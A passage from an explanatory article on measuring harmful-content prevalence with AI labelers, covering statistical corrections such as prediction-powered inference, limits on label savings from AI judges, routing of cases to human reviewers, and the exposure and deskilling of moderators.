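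Testing a new model doesn't necessarily require people to view more content. Engineers can run it on items that people have already labeled, and the labels stay valid until the policy changes. The labeled items become less useful as real content changes and as engineers adjust their prompts to do well on them. If staff replaced a quarter of the violating items at each of four updates a year, people would view another 15,000 items annually. Over 230 working days, that is about 65 items a day for the whole platform, which is still a lot of abuse but small compared with what moderators see now.

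### Combining human and model labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced another way to use a small human sample to correct a large number of model labels. The method measures the average difference between human and model labels on that sample, then adjusts the model's overall figure by that difference, without estimating r and f separately.

Suppose the model labels millions of views and flags 0.68% of them. People then check a random sample of 20,000 of these views. The model flagged 136 of the sample (0.68%), but people find 40 violations (0.20%). The model's figure is therefore 0.48 percentage points too high on this sample, and subtracting that from the overall 0.68% gives 0.20%.

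The difference depends mostly on the number of false alarms in the human sample, which is about 100 but could easily be 20 higher or lower by chance. If the platform ignored the model and just counted the violations people found, that count would typically vary by only about 12 either way. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a tuned version that gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the best weight is about 0.26.

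The table compares several ways of using 20,000 human labels, at the same error rates.

| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points | Violating items people see |
|---|---|---|
| People label random views, without a model | ±0.06 | 40 |
| Same views, with the Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.11 | 40 |
| Same views, with prediction-powered inference | ±0.10 | 40 |
| Same views, with the tuned version | ±0.05 | 40 |
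| People label 1,000 flagged views and 19,000 passed ones | ±0.03 | 269 |

For abuse this rare, both simple corrections are less precise than ignoring the model, and the tuned version is only slightly more precise. The model helps much more when it is used to choose which items people review, because flagged views contain most of the violations, but this exposes people to nearly seven times as much abuse. Reviewing 200 flagged views instead of 1,000 would give a margin of error of about ±0.05 and expose people to 57 violations. A platform should therefore choose the least precise estimate that still supports the decision it has to make.

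Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is generally more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction and that the tuned version does best of the three. They also used the methods to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave ranges 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for the tuned version. The lowest prevalence in their simulations was 10%, 50 times the rate in the example.

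Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the human sample has a different mix of violating and harmless items from the traffic, as a gold set does, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. But the correction requires r and f to be the same in the sample and the traffic. A gold set full of borderline items will usually break this condition, so a random sample of real views is safer with either method.

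### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the required number of human labels by more than half. This limit holds however many items the judge labels.

Suppose a new safety classifier is right 95% of the time and the AI labeler checking it is right 93% of the time. When they disagree, the labeler is more likely than the classifier to be wrong, so engineers learn little about the classifier from a disagreement. To measure the classifier's accuracy as precisely as they could with 1,000 human labels alone, they would need at least 500 human labels alongside the AI labels.

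The proof assumes that:

- each verdict is simply right or wrong;
- people label a random sample;
- the method gives the correct answer on average;
- the method doesn't use the content of the items to predict where the judge will fail;
- the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates.

Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when judges give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum saving in human labels rises from half to three quarters. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, savings above half were rare and occurred mainly when strong models judged much weaker ones. The limit doesn't apply to the design in which people check flagged and passed views separately, because its human sample isn't random.

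The limit of one half applies to measuring a model's accuracy. When measuring prevalence, the possible saving depends on how closely the labeler's verdicts correlate with people's, and for rare abuse that correlation depends heavily on f. The table holds prevalence at 0.2% and recall at 90%.

| False positive rate | Most human labels that a model can save |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 58% |
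| 0.05% | 70% |

Reducing false alarms is therefore one of the best ways to reduce the human labeling that measurement requires. As Dorner and colleagues also show, an AI labeler's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how much human labeling it saves. This is because a labeler that marked all content as harmless would score very highly on agreement but save no human labeling.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the size of the human sample and warns that treating model labels as correct makes the sample too small. A platform that has just replaced its reviewers has a financial reason to make this mistake.

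### Sending individual cases to people

People need to review only a sample for measurement, but platforms also send them individual cases that a model might have got wrong. Bachar and colleagues built their method of predicting labeling errors into a system for choosing these cases.

Besides yes and no, the labeler could answer that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy didn't cover the case. A second, much simpler model used these answers and the labeler's confidence to estimate the chance that the verdict was right, and if it fell below a threshold, the video went to a person. The design sends cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and uses gaps in the policy to improve the rules. A clearer rule could settle many later cases without anyone viewing them.

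Each video test contained about 300 videos, including 45 that the labeler had mislabeled. With GPT-4o mini as the labeler, the system sent 80 videos to people, while the best simpler rule sent 107. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system sent only 15, so at least 30 of the 45 mislabeled videos would have gone through without review.

A platform that chooses Gemini 2.0 Flash for its accuracy could mistakenly conclude that few errors remain because the model flags few items for human review. A better threshold for review wouldn't solve this if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

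The reported savings are also doubtful. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a human review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected mistake. Reviewing 80 videos would then cost as much as 51 undetected mistakes, more than the 45 that GPT-4o mini made. Yet they report that the system cut costs from $42 to $22, because their formula counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice: it removes the charge for the mistake and also gives a credit for catching it.

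Human review could still be well worth paying for, since these prices cover only reviewers' time and the customers a company might lose. Missing a video of abuse can do far more harm than annoying an advertiser. The prices also leave out the harm that viewing it can do to the reviewer. A platform should set different thresholds for different harms and account for reviewers' exposure as well as their wages.

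To find the model's confident mistakes, people need to check a random sample of the items it passed. If the model always passes celebratory drone-strike footage, and such footage makes up one view in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 passed views for a 95% chance of seeing one example, and they would need several examples to notice a pattern. Random checks are therefore good at finding common blind spots but poor at finding rare ones, which is a reason to pay for the targeted search for unfamiliar content as well.

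People's exposure will usually depend more on how many individual cases they review than on the measurement. Suppose a platform receives a million items a day, with the same prevalence and error rates as before. The labeler flags about 6,800 of them, including 1,800 real violations. If people confirm every flag, they view about 657,000 violating items a year, more than 40 times as many as in the measurement budget for 20 languages. But if nobody confirms the flags, the platform removes about 5,000 harmless items a day by mistake.

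Lowering f to 0.05% would reduce those mistakes to about 500 a day, which an appeals process might be able to handle. The platform could then reasonably remove most flagged gore without a person reviewing it first. Reaching such a low rate would be much harder for extremist content, because legitimate and violating posts can contain the same footage.

### The people who still have to look

The reviewers who remain will tend to see worse material. In the design with 1,000 flagged views and 19,000 passed ones, more than a quarter of the flagged views are violations, and many of the others are close to violating. If a few specialists check all the flagged views while others check the passed ones, the specialists get almost all of the exposure. Mixing the two sets lowers the share of violations to about 1.3%. The whole check would take one person ten days, so ten people could each work one day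 and see about 27 violations. This may be safer than having one person do it all, if viewing such material every day does the most damage.

Shuffling also makes the check more accurate. Someone who looks only at passed views will see a violation about once in 5,000 items and may stop expecting one. Accuracy also depends on how often reviewers raise false alarms. If they wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless items as violations, the 19,000 passed views will produce about 19 false "misses" alongside 4 real ones, and the labeler's miss rate will appear almost six times as high as it is. Specialists can correct this by rechecking only those 23 items.

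Reviewers may also defer to the model. Suppose a reviewer who sees the model's label accepts one in ten of its false alarms. Among the 1,000 flagged views, the count of violations would rise from 265 to about 339, and the model's precision would appear to be 34% instead of 27%. The platform would then trust the model more and probably pay for fewer checks. It can avoid this by hiding the model's label until the reviewer has decided.

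Hiding everything the model wrote from reviewers may be unkind. Pinterest's labeler returns a short reason with each verdict. A warning about what an image contains could help a reviewer prepare for it, perhaps more than blurring does. The platform could show a plain description without the verdict. The description would still influence the reviewer somewhat, so it would be better to show only a general warning in the random checks used to evaluate the model.

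Reviewers' loss of skill is harder to deal with. The experienced reviewers who supply correct answers for Meta's tests presumably learned by judging many ordinary cases. If models take over those cases, new reviewers will start with the most difficult ones, and a company may eventually run out of people who can tell when the model is wrong. To keep enough skilled reviewers, it will probably have to give them regular practice on ordinary cases, which exposes them to more abhorrent content than the sampling formulas require. None of the studies described here measured how quickly reviewers lose this skill or how often they defer to a model, so a platform should test both before it lets experienced reviewers go.
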